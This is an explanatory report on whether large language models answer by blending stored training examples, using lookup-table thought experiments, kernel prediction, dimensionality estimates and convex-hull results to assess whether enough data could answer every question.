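# Do large language models interpolate their training data, and could enough data answer every question?

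## The claim, and three things interpolation can mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and produces the words likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use this ability to answer questions. Developers make such a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it is good at predicting the text in a vast collection of writing, called the training corpus.

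Researchers disagree about why language models' answers are so often right. Some think a model stores much of its training text and answers by interpolation, meaning that it retrieves stored examples that resemble the question and blends them. Others think training on enough text produces something closer to understanding, in the modest sense of a compact rule or model of the subject that works where stored examples don't help.

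If interpolation is the whole story, it seems to follow that a big enough corpus would make every question answerable. In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. A language model matches patterns in text. Faced with a question, it finds similar stored examples and combines them.
2. Adding text to the corpus puts more stored examples near any given question.
3. The nearer the examples, the smaller the error in the blend.
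4. So at some amount of text, the data-size threshold, every question that words can express has neighbors close enough to blend into a right answer.

Step 1 is a claim about machines that exist today, which this report calls the mechanism claim. The remaining steps lead to a threshold claim about data, which would apply to any machine that blends, whether or not anyone has built it. Either claim could be true without the other. Present models might only blend, and some questions might still have no close neighbors in any text because nobody has made the observation that would answer them. Or present models might have learned rules, even though a machine without rules could answer every question by blending text from a large enough archive. Similarly, a pupil who can multiply doesn't need a printed table of products, but the table also works, up to the largest numbers it includes.

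Step 3 implicitly assumes that similar questions have similar answers. "Is 7,919 a prime number?" and "Is 7,917 a prime number?" differ by one digit, but the answer to the first is yes and the answer to the second is no.

### How a language model learns

Before training, software splits the corpus into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each position, the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters so that the model would give that token a slightly higher probability. This step repeats across the whole corpus, without anyone labelling the text as fact, joke or arithmetic.

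The score is called the loss and can be measured in bits. A token to which the model gave probability *p* adds −log₂ *p* bits, so a token given probability 1/2 adds one bit and a token given probability 1 adds none. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written after OpenAI released its model GPT-3 in 2020, Gwern Branwen described what a model learns as the loss falls, measuring it per character instead of per token. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers it to about 5, and knowing which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to appear together brings it a little below 3. Around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People playing the same guessing game get to roughly 0.7.

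The late gains in prediction are tiny. Gwern estimates that a model that picked "he" or "she" at random for a woman named Janelle would lose less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the mistake. So a model can get most of the available score from fairly shallow regularities, and the dispute is about what accounts for the small remainder.

Developers now usually add a further stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a task, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs the code. Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In its 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits that model to years of work on pretraining (the next-token stage), reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend).

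This stage makes the mechanism claim less clear. The model generates the attempts itself, and training may reinforce some solutions that no person ever wrote down. Anyone who says that a model interpolates its training data has to decide whether these attempts count as data. If they do, the corpus is no longer a fixed body of human writing, and step 2 of the argument has a second source of data.

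### One word, three senses

"Interpolation" is also a term in geometry and in statistics, with a different meaning in each. An example with five points can show the difference. Suppose a machine has stored the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with their squares, 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, without being told the rule. It is then asked which numbers go with 2.5 and 10. The correct answers are 6.25 and 100.

**Interpolation in the broad sense** means retrieving and blending stored answers, as in the argument above. "Interpolation" on its own always has this meaning here. The simplest version averages the two nearest stored answers. For 2.5 that gives (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5, which is close to the correct 6.25. For 10 the nearest stored points are 3 and 4, so the average is 12.5, far from the correct 100.

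**Convex-hull interpolation** is the geometric sense, and it describes where a question lies. A new point counts as interpolation if it is a weighted average of the training points, with weights that are not negative and that sum to one. The number 2.5 qualifies, being half of 2 plus half of 3. The number 10 does not, since no such average of numbers from 0 to 4 can exceed 4. How the machine finds its answer is irrelevant here: a calculator that squares its input is also "interpolating" at 2.5. (Matters change a good deal when questions vary in thousands of ways at once instead of one.)

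The statistical sense is **the interpolation regime**, which *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) describes as the situation in which a model has enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly or almost perfectly. The curve *y* = *x*² fits the five squares perfectly. So does *y* = *x*² + *x*(*x*−1)(*x*−2)(*x*−3)(*x*−4), because the added term is zero at every stored point.

| Method | Error on the five stored points | Answer at 2.5 | Answer at 10 |
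|---|---|---|---|
| Blend the two nearest answers | 0 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| *y* = *x*² | 0 | 6.25 | 100 |
| *y* = *x*² plus the added term | 0 | 7.66 | 30,340 |

All the methods in the table are in the interpolation regime, including the blending method, which returns the stored answer when the question matches a stored one. Only one of them has the rule. So a statistician who reports that a network "interpolates its training data" hasn't said whether it works by blending.

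The data-size threshold is easily confused with the *interpolation threshold* of statistics, which is the number of parameters at which a model first fits its training data exactly. For a polynomial through five points, the interpolation threshold is five, one coefficient per point. The data-size threshold is a number of examples. In the toy case, if the numbers whose squares are stored are *h* apart, blending two neighboring squares in proportion to their closeness gives an error of at most *h*²/4. To answer every question between 0 and 4 to within 0.01, *h* must be 0.2 or less, so the squares of 21 evenly spaced numbers are enough. The question 10 has no data-size threshold, because no blend of squares from that range can exceed 16. Going from five points to 21 brings the blending method up to its data-size threshold, but it also raises the interpolation threshold to 21, because 21 arbitrary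 points require 21 coefficients.

Something like the table's last column occurs in real networks. Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on strings made of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. Such strings obey two rules, that the counts match and that an *a* never follows a *b*. The researchers then gave the network openings that already broke the order rule, such as *abaa*, and checked whether it would still balance the counts. It did in 43.7% of cases, compared with zero for an untrained network. They also trained one network with an extra push toward balancing the counts on such openings, and another with a push against it. Both reached the same minimal loss on test strings as the original network, but their success rates on the broken openings differed greatly.

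Broken openings never occur in the data, so the loss does not depend on what a network does with them. Even infinitely many more training strings of the same kind would not change that. This is a problem for the threshold claim, which is only about the amount of text. But the 43.7% result is also hard to explain by blending alone, because the network sometimes applied half of a two-part rule to inputs of a kind it had no examples of. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases, the built-in tendency of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

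### Who holds which part

The best-known popular statement of the mechanism claim is "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang published in *The New Yorker* in February 2023. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail, and the software that displays it fills the gaps by averaging nearby pixels. Chiang suggested that ChatGPT does much the same with the text of the internet. He also made a point that can support the opposing view. The best way to compress a file full of worked sums, he wrote, is to store the rules of arithmetic, which a program can use to regenerate the sums. He took GPT-3's errors with larger numbers as a sign that it had not learned those rules.

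In February 2024, François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, put the claim more bluntly, saying that language models are a big curve fitted to a very large dataset and that "they work via memorization and interpolation" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Chollet added that this is enough for known, fixed tasks, as long as nothing new comes up. He therefore accepts the mechanism claim but rejects the threshold claim, at least for a world where new things keep coming up.

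The statement described the models of its day, and Chollet's position has since developed. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still judged that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) named the refinement loop as the year's main theme. In this loop, a system improves its solution to each task over repeated rounds instead of answering straight from what training stored. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), which Chollet reviewed before publication, reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models of how they work. It calls this "meaningful progress towards generalization", though not artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*,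 Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the field's reliance on scale, accepted that the model builds such symbolic models and said the key unknown is how robust the ability is.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December the foundation behind the tests was preparing another test, aimed at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Chollet's 2024 remark no longer describes the best current models, which reason at length and have been trained with reinforcement learning. Chollet need not retract it, though, because it was about a curve rather than this kind of system.

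Jeremy Howard, who co-developed an early pretrained language model in 2018 and has today's models do most of the typing when he programs, still defended the mechanism claim in a podcast interview released in March 2026. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Anthropic's model Claude had written it in the programming language Rust, and Anthropic had given the model no compiler source code to consult. Howard still considered the result a blend of Rust code and LLVM, a widely used compiler project that appeared many times in the training data. As evidence, he cited a design choice that Claude's compiler shares with LLVM and no other compiler, and that LLVM's creator now regards as a mistake.

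A shared oddity like that is good evidence of borrowing in the part where it occurs. It is much weaker evidence of how the model fitted thousands of other parts together in another language. Howard conceded that the training data can be combined in so many ways that nobody yet knows the limits, but insisted that models fail badly outside it. It is hard to say where "outside" begins. If every abstract recombination of existing texts counts as inside, very little is left outside. Labeling a failure "outside the data" after the fact explains nothing, so the mechanism claim needs to predict failures beforehand.

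Gwern's essay reaches the opposite conclusion from some of the same premises. The strong scaling hypothesis, as Gwern states it, is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they need only train ever larger versions on more data, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict everything. Gwern grants that networks memorize first because that is easier. A general procedure for addition takes up as much space in a network as tens of thousands of worked sums, so a network trained on a small corpus stores the sums. A corpus the size of the internet contains far too many sums to store, and at some point the most compact way to predict them all is to learn addition. Chiang's remark about compression rests on the same idea, which Gwern uses to predict what larger models will learn.

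More text therefore supplies closer neighbors, which makes blending more accurate. Storing it also takes up more of a fixed-size network's capacity, which favors learning the rule. The disagreement is largely about which effect dominates.

Gwern also had doubts about the forecast, including that it "might require more text than exists", but credited GPT-3's performance with overcoming them. The blogger nost (2021) was not persuaded. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost accepted three steps of the enthusiasts' case: loss will keep falling as developers add data and computing power, it may fall all the way to the true randomness of text, and a model that captured every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities. But nost doubted that abilities would arrive fast enough along the way to matter, because they might need one more factor of ten in scale or a hundred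 more factors of ten.

In the same draft, nost predicted that larger models would not be smarter than GPT-3 in any new way, which GPT-6 Astra has plainly shown to be wrong. But that model was also trained with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from its success what training on more text alone would have achieved. Nost's distinction applies to blending as well as to learning rules. A data-size threshold could exist in principle and still be 10^100 times larger than all the text people have written.

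## Answering by lookup alone: how large the table would be

The threshold claim is true of at least one simple machine, a lookup table. It stores questions with their answers and returns the stored answer when a new question exactly matches a stored one. Writing uses a finite set of symbols, so there are finitely many questions up to any given length, and a finite table could list them all. The data-size threshold for this machine is the number of those questions, which we can estimate.

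### Counting the questions

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and every question is 20 tokens long, roughly 100 characters of English. Each position can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so there are 50,000^20 possible strings, or about 10^94.

Almost all of these are gibberish. To count only the plausible ones, we need to know how predictable English is. Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), measured this by having a person guess passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson one letter at a time, trying again after each wrong guess. With the previous 100 letters in view, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From the number of guesses at each letter, Shannon calculated that the next letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information. At about one bit per letter, there are about 2^100, or 10^30, plausible 100-character questions.

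The figure of 10^30 is rough. The true number could be higher, because the first few letters of a passage are harder to guess than later ones, or lower, because questions may be more formulaic than a biography.

For comparison, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. Rounded up to 100 trillion, that is 10^14 tokens. Each 20-token passage starts at a different token, so the corpus contains at most 10^14 such passages. Only a small fraction of them will be questions with an answer nearby.

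| What counts as a possible question | Number of forms | Largest share the corpus could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of 20 tokens | 10^94 | 1 in 10^80 |
| 100 characters of English at 1.3 bits each | 10^39 | 1 in 10^25 |
| 100 characters of English at 1 bit each | 10^30 | 1 in 10^16 |
| 100 characters of English at 0.6 bits each | 10^18 | 1 in 10,000 |

More text doesn't help much, because doubling the corpus only doubles the number of passages, while doubling the length of the questions squares the number of forms, from 10^30 to 10^60. A present model also couldn't store the full table, even if someone supplied it, since a trillion parameters at 16 bits each hold about 10^13 bits. Models copy some of their training text word for word, but that text can cover only a tiny part of the table.

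In practice, a table would answer more questions than these shares suggest, because people ask some questions over and over. Many of the 10^30 forms are also different wordings of the same question. A machine that recognized them as the same would need far fewer entries, but recognizing them takes more than lookup.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a table of this kind to argue against the theory that being intelligent, at least in conversation, means being able to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The theory grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

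Block imagined a large team of programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation between two parties in which one party's contributions all make sense. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on for an hour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the machine by its now common name, Blockhead, and compares its method to a lookup in a hash table, which programs use to fetch a stored value by its key.

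The machine always has a sensible reply, so it counts as intelligent under the theory. Block thought that it had "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. Two systems could therefore respond identically to everything anyone might say, even if only one were intelligent. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

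If Block is right, even a machine with enough data to handle every hour-long conversation could lack understanding, and we couldn't tell from its answers alone.

### The objection from size

Block himself worked out the numbers behind the objection that nobody could build the machine. He started from an old estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's test, which gives 10^1500 conversations. He answered that the machine need only be logically possible, because the theory was meant as an account of what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute that. This is a fair defense of Block's argument, but it doesn't support the threshold claim if that claim is about text that people could actually collect.

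The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) estimated a much larger number in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He limited the judge to 500 characters a turn, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words, and still estimated about 10^367 possible inputs per turn. He put the total for 50 turns at about 10^17,500, though raising his per-turn figure to the 50th power gives about 10^18,350. Most of those inputs are common words in a meaningless order. At Shannon's estimate of one bit of information per character, a 500-character turn has only about 10^150 plausible forms, still far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

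In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Stuart Shieber (2006) asked how long a conversation the largest possible table could handle. Physicists estimate that the universe can hold at most about 10^120 bits of information, which Shieber rounded up to 10^200 to be safe. The table doubles in size with every bit of conversation it has to cover, and 10^200 is about 2^670. At one bit per character, a table filling the universe would therefore cover only 670 characters, or about 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech.

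A judge can't try every conversation, so Shieber also showed what a sample could prove. Suppose that a machine can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible sequences of remarks. If the judge picks 1,000 sequences at random, the chance that the machine responds sensibly to more than three-quarters of them is about 1 in 10^27. Passing such a test therefore shows that the machine can handle a large part of all possible sequences, which no table could do for conversations longer than a minute. The argument requires a random sample, because ordinary users ask familiar questions and a table could do well on those.

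Block suggested several ways to shrink the machine. The programmers could restrict the judge to Basic English, which has 850 words. They could aim to match an ordinary, easily distracted person, and combine a smaller table with tricks from ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords. McDermott objected that such tricks change the method. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, a pure table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. A program that saves the name and inserts it later needs only one branch, because it replaces the others with ordinary computation.

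### Levesque's addition books

Hector Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) made the same issue easier to examine by replacing conversation with arithmetic. Levesque challenged John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. Native speakers find his answers perfectly good, yet he understands none of them, even if he learns the book by heart. Levesque asked what such a book would have to contain.

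In Levesque's version of Searle's Chinese room, a person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return the sum of each list. Book A is a lookup table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then to the section given by the second, and after the twentieth finds the sum written there. Levesque agreed with Searle that this person isn't adding. But Book A needs 10^200 entries. A partial copy with 10^20 entries, about the limit of what anyone could build in 2009, would almost never contain a list chosen at random.

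Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table for adding single digits, with instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. It handles all 10^200 lists. Levesque argued that anyone who memorizes the pamphlet really has learned to add, whether or not they realize it.

Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10^20 entries. The person adds the list one number at a time, using the device at each step and keeping track of the carries. Levesque counted this as real addition too, with ten-digit blocks in place of single digits. So a method can rely on an enormous table and still be a general procedure, as long as it breaks new problems into stored ones and extends easily to longer lists. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the user would look up the answer in one step and wouldn't have learned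 to add.

Levesque concluded that if nobody can fake the addition of twenty numbers, it is absurd to think anyone could fake unrestricted conversation in Chinese. I see no flaw in this as an argument against pure lookup. It is weaker against every other method short of understanding, because a remark in conversation, unlike a sum, has more than one right answer. An approximate method that fails at sums might still give acceptable replies in conversation.

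Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns the contrast between the books into a definition. A system memorizes if its description has to grow with the number of its answers, and it knows a subject if a description of fixed length covers an unlimited number of answers. A multiplication table for the numbers up to 10 has 100 entries and one for the numbers up to 100 has 10,000, while the instructions for long multiplication stay the same length. Choi adds that a finite rulebook can't handle arithmetic by lookup at all, because there are infinitely many numbers. That holds only if questions can be of any length. If they have a maximum length, a finite table could hold every answer, and the objection to it is its size.

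### Who writes down the answers

Even with unlimited storage, someone would still have to fill in the table, and the argument that a complete table exists assumes this work has been done. When Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. Shannon noted that a complete list of a person's guesses, one for every possible run of preceding letters, could replace the person in his experiment. But somebody would first have to make all the guesses, and there are about 10^143 possible runs of 100 letters and spaces. Whoever writes the table has to answer every question that might come up in conversation, not only the ones a person is actually asked.

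A correct table can exist without anyone knowing which one it is. For the question of whether a particular 300-digit number is prime, there are two possible one-line tables, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". One of them is correct, but someone has to test the number to find out which. McDermott describes a table that returns a proof or a refutation of any mathematical conjecture short enough to type. Such a table is among all the possible tables, but so are vastly more that contain only gibberish. Other questions can't be answered in advance even in principle, such as Block's example of a question about the latest events in the Middle East.

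McDermott challenged Block's verdict on the machine by asking where its answers come from. He first imagined actors preparing replies to everything the judge might say in the next turn, then in the next two turns, and so on until they had recorded the whole table. At every stage the judge is talking to the actors, with a longer and longer delay. But a program that modeled a human mind could fill in the table instead. McDermott argued that the table would then be an optimized version of that program, and that anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too. Block and McDermott disagree about whether the finished table could be intelligent, but on either view people or a program had to work out each answer in advance.

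For a training corpus, its writers did this work. Pure lookup can repeat what they wrote, including their mistakes, but only when someone asks the same question in the same words. To answer every question that words can express, a machine must also use its stored answers for questions that are not in the table. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses one proposal of this kind, that language models are more like "fuzzy hash tables", which retrieve approximately, than like multiplication tables.

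Approximate retrieval could make the table for Levesque's sums much smaller. Each ten-digit number can be sorted into one of ten groups by its first digit, counting leading zeros. The table then stores the sum of the groups' midpoints for every sequence of twenty groups, which takes 10^20 entries instead of 10^200. For a random list, the stored sum is typically off by about 1 percent and almost never exactly right.

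## Answering by blending nearby examples

The coarse table for Levesque's sums is a crude form of blending. Statisticians have studied better forms for decades, so we can work out how much data blending needs.

### Distance, weight, average

The simplest version, nearest-neighbor prediction, finds the stored question closest to the new one and returns its answer. Kernel prediction uses all the stored questions but gives more weight to the close ones. The kernel is the function that turns distance into weight. The machine works in three steps:

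1. Measure the distance from the new question to every stored question.
2. Use the kernel to give each stored answer a weight, which shrinks as the distance grows.
3. Multiply each stored answer by its weight, add up the results and divide by the total weight.

If the stored questions are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, with answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the predicted answer to a new question *x* is

*f*(*x*) = [*K*(*x*, *x*₁)*y*₁ + … + *K*(*x*, *x*ₙ)*y*ₙ] / [*K*(*x*, *x*₁) + … + *K*(*x*, *x*ₙ)],

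where *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) is the weight of the *i*-th stored answer.

Suppose three apartments of 60, 90 and 100 square meters rent for 900, 1,300 and 1,500 euros, and we want to estimate the rent of one with 70 square meters. We give each rent a weight that halves with every 10 square meters of difference in size. The sizes differ from 70 by 10, 20 and 30 square meters, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The estimate is the weighted average, (450 + 325 + 187.5)/0.875 = 1,100 euros. Nearest-neighbor prediction would give 900 euros.

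Whoever uses the method chooses the halving distance. If it is very short, the closest apartment gets almost all the weight, and the method becomes nearest-neighbor prediction. If it is very long, every apartment gets the same estimate, the plain average of 1,233 euros.

To blend text, a program must first turn each question into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that it can compute distances between questions. Retrieval-based language models look up passages this way while they run. The numbers the program uses determine which questions count as close. A vector that records only spelling would put the questions about 7,919 and 7,917 close together, even though their answers are opposite.

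### How many examples it takes

Suppose that *d* numbers between 0 and 1 describe each question, and that the distance between two questions is the largest difference in any one of those numbers. Suppose also that questions a distance *s* apart have answers that differ by at most *L* × *s*. If we can tolerate an error of *e*, every new question needs a stored neighbor within a distance of *e*/*L*.

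One way to guarantee this is to cut the range of each number into *L*/*e* equal intervals, which divides the space of questions into (*L*/*e*)^*d* cells. If each cell holds one stored example, any new question shares a cell with an example close enough to answer it. The table shows what happens when *L*/*e* is 10.

| Dimensions (*d*) | Examples needed | Examples needed if the answers are also smooth | Share of each dimension's range that the nearest 1% of examples span |
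|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 10^10 | 10^5 | 63% |
| 30 | 10^30 | 10^15 | 86% |

The mathematician Richard Bellman called this kind of growth the curse of dimensionality. The last column shows the same problem in terms of distance. If examples are spread evenly over 30 dimensions, a box that holds 1 percent of them has to cover 86 percent of the range in every dimension, so the examples in it are hardly nearby.

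Putting each example at the center of its cell allows cells twice as wide, which cuts the number of examples needed from 10^30 to about 10^21. No method can do better using only the stored answers and the limit *L*. With fewer examples, some question has no stored neighbor within *e*/*L*. The answers could rise or fall by more than *e* on the way to that question without breaking the limit or changing any stored answer, and the data wouldn't show which. The large numbers therefore come from the lack of other information, not from averaging. To need fewer examples, a method has to use more information about the subject than the fact that similar questions have similar answers.

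Smoothness is one such piece of knowledge. If the slope of the answers also changes gradually, a machine can fit a sloping line or plane through neighboring examples instead of a flat average. Its error shrinks with the square of the distance, as it did for the squares of numbers earlier, and the number of examples needed falls to roughly its square root. In 30 dimensions, that is still 10^15 examples. A corpus of 10^14 passages, the generous figure used for lookup, would cover 14 dimensions at *L*/*e* = 10 without smoothness and 28 with it.

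### Two million photographs

Blending has nevertheless worked in cases where these numbers make it look hopeless. *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs* (Hays and Efros, 2007) describes a program that fills a hole in a photograph, such as one left by cutting out an unwanted building. The program has no model of what a building or a lake is. It summarizes the picture's edges and colors on a coarse grid, finds the 200 stored photographs with the most similar summaries, copies a suitable patch from one of them, and blends the seam.

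Hays and Efros got very discouraging results with 10,000 stored photographs, but the quality jumped when they enlarged the collection to about two million. The final collection had 2.3 million. In a test without a time limit, viewers judged the completed pictures to be real photographs 37 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for actual photographs. A person had picked the best of 20 suggested completions for each picture.

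The typical distance to the nearest example shrinks as *n*^(−1/*d*), where *n* is the number of examples and *d* is the number of dimensions in which they vary. Each summary in the program contains several hundred numbers. If these varied independently, 200 times as many photographs would bring the nearest match only 1 or 2 percent closer. With ten dimensions, the match would be about 40 percent closer. The jump in quality therefore suggests that photographs of scenes vary in far fewer than several hundred independent ways. The task also doesn't require a very close match, because many different patches of sky or shoreline look right in the same hole.

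### How many dimensions text has

Photographs of a turning head may have a million pixels each, but one number, the angle of the head, accounts for all the differences between them, so the set has an intrinsic dimension of 1. The number of examples needed for blending depends on this dimension, not on the number of pixels, provided that the machine measures distance along the curve on which the pictures lie.

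In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) used this idea to explain why larger networks improve at such a regular rate. The loss of a well-trained network falls in proportion to *N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of parameters and α is the scaling exponent. In their account, a network uses its parameters to divide the *d*-dimensional surface on which the data lie into about *N* regions, each with a width of *N*^(−1/*d*), so halving the width takes 2^*d* times as many parameters. If the network gives a constant answer in each region, its error is proportional to the width and its squared error to *N*^(−2/*d*). Many networks can instead fit a sloping piece in each region, which makes the squared error proportional to *N*^(−4/*d*), so α should be about 4/*d*.

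The prediction fit well when Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks with a controlled number of input features. It fit less well for language. The exponent of 0.076 for GPT-type models implies 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90 inside the models. They had treated 4/*d* as a lower limit on the exponent, so a higher exponent doesn't contradict the theory. One explanation they offer is that the answer may be a sum of separate parts, each depending on only a few dimensions. With ten intervals per dimension, a single 30-dimensional problem takes 10^30 cells, while three independent ten-dimensional parts take 3 × 10^10 in total. A network that found such parts would be doing more than blending whole examples.

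In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) derived a similar law for the amount of data. If answers change at a limited rate as the input changes, the squared error should fall at least as fast as *n*^(−2/(2+*d*)), apart from slower-growing factors, where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the intrinsic dimension of the data. They measured intrinsic dimensions of roughly 13 to 20 for text and trained models with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and simple stories. The observed exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the predictions. The match is looser than it sounds because a small difference in the exponent corresponds to a large difference in dimension. An exponent of 0.10 corresponds to 18 dimensions, and 0.14 corresponds to 12.

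Estimates for language therefore range from 13 to more than 90. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses a different conversion, *d* = 2/α, which turns the same exponent of 0.076 into 26 dimensions, and warns that such figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The threshold claim depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Spread over 15 dimensions, 10^14 examples give a resolution of almost nine steps in each dimension, which might be enough for a useful blend, but over 90 dimensions they give fewer than two.

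A correct exponent is also weak evidence of blending, because a theory without any surface can predict it. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent from only two statistics: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they move apart, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. Its formula has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched the data-scaling curves of GPT-2 and LLaMA style models on two collections of text.

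### Almost every question lies outside the hull

Convex-hull interpolation, in which a new point is a weighted average of the training points, also becomes harder as dimensions increase. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that such interpolation almost never happens above 100 dimensions. For points spread evenly through a ball, they gave a threshold of *N* = 2^(*d*/2)/*d* training points, below which a new point almost surely falls outside the hull. That is about 10^13 points for *d* = 100 and 2 × 10^74 for *d* = 512.

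The formula's estimate is far too low. It comes from a 1988 theorem about when all the points in a set are corners of their own hull. Near 2^(*d*/2) points, it becomes likely that at least one lies inside the hull of the others, but a new point's chance of landing inside is still tiny. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019) proved in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* that when *d* is large, the hull of (*d*/2*x*)^(*d*/2) random points fills a share *e*^(−*x*) of the ball, where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718…. With *x* = 1, this means that (*d*/2)^(*d*/2) points fill about 37 percent of the ball.

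The threshold also depends on the shape. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020) report in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* that it is about 2.14^*d* for a solid cube.

| Dimensions | Formula in Balestriero and colleagues | Cube: hull starts to fill most of it | Ball: hull fills 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^13 | 10^33 | 10^85 |
| 512 | 10^74 | 10^169 | 10^616 |

The correction makes the conclusion stronger. But real images don't fill a ball or a cube evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They ran about a million training photographs and 100,000 test photographs through a pretrained network that describes each one with 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90 percent of the test photographs lay inside the hull of the training photographs. The share fell to 26 percent with 20 numbers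 and 1 percent with 30. They concluded that today's networks extrapolate, and that whether an input lies inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will get it right.

This refutes the claim that networks succeed because new questions fall inside the hull, but not the claim that they answer by blending nearby examples, which doesn't require new questions to be inside it. For example, if 360 stored points are evenly spaced around a circle, their hull is a polygon with 360 sides, and any new point on the circle between two of them lies outside it. Yet every new point is within half a degree of a stored one, so averaging the neighbors' answers works well if answers vary smoothly around the circle.

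Images may be in a similar position, though the gap is larger. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every test image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, lies outside the training hull. It gives the extent of extrapolation as about 27 percent of the hull's diameter and describes the images as not too far outside.

### Blending along a learned surface

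Those who say models answer by blending training examples reply that the blending follows a curved surface, called a manifold, which the model finds during training. Chollet and Watson's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2025) gives a standard version of this argument, using handwritten digits. These digits occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel grids, and a series of small changes can turn one digit into another through images that still look like digits. Points between two digits on the manifold are therefore digits too, although the pixel-by-pixel average of the two usually isn't. According to the textbook, deep learning models do no more than "crude interpolation between its training samples", so the training data must cover the manifold densely.

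*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) looked for the surface in image classifiers. Each classifier represented an image as 128 numbers just before classifying it. A second network compressed these to as few as 4 to 8 numbers and then restored them, and the classifier kept its accuracy. In that smaller space, most test images did lie inside the training hull. But closeness to training images predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull, as we would expect if the classifiers blend nearby examples.

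The result is less decisive than it looks, because closeness may be an effect of getting the answer right rather than the cause. By its last layer, a network has already sorted most images into clusters by class, and an image far from every cluster is one that the network has failed to sort.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks that most predictions probably lie outside the hull but are still close to interpolation on the manifold, which would make both sides right. But no evidence could count against the manifold reply in its loosest form. We can draw a smooth curve through any finite set of points, including the test questions, so there is always some surface on which the model could be said to interpolate.

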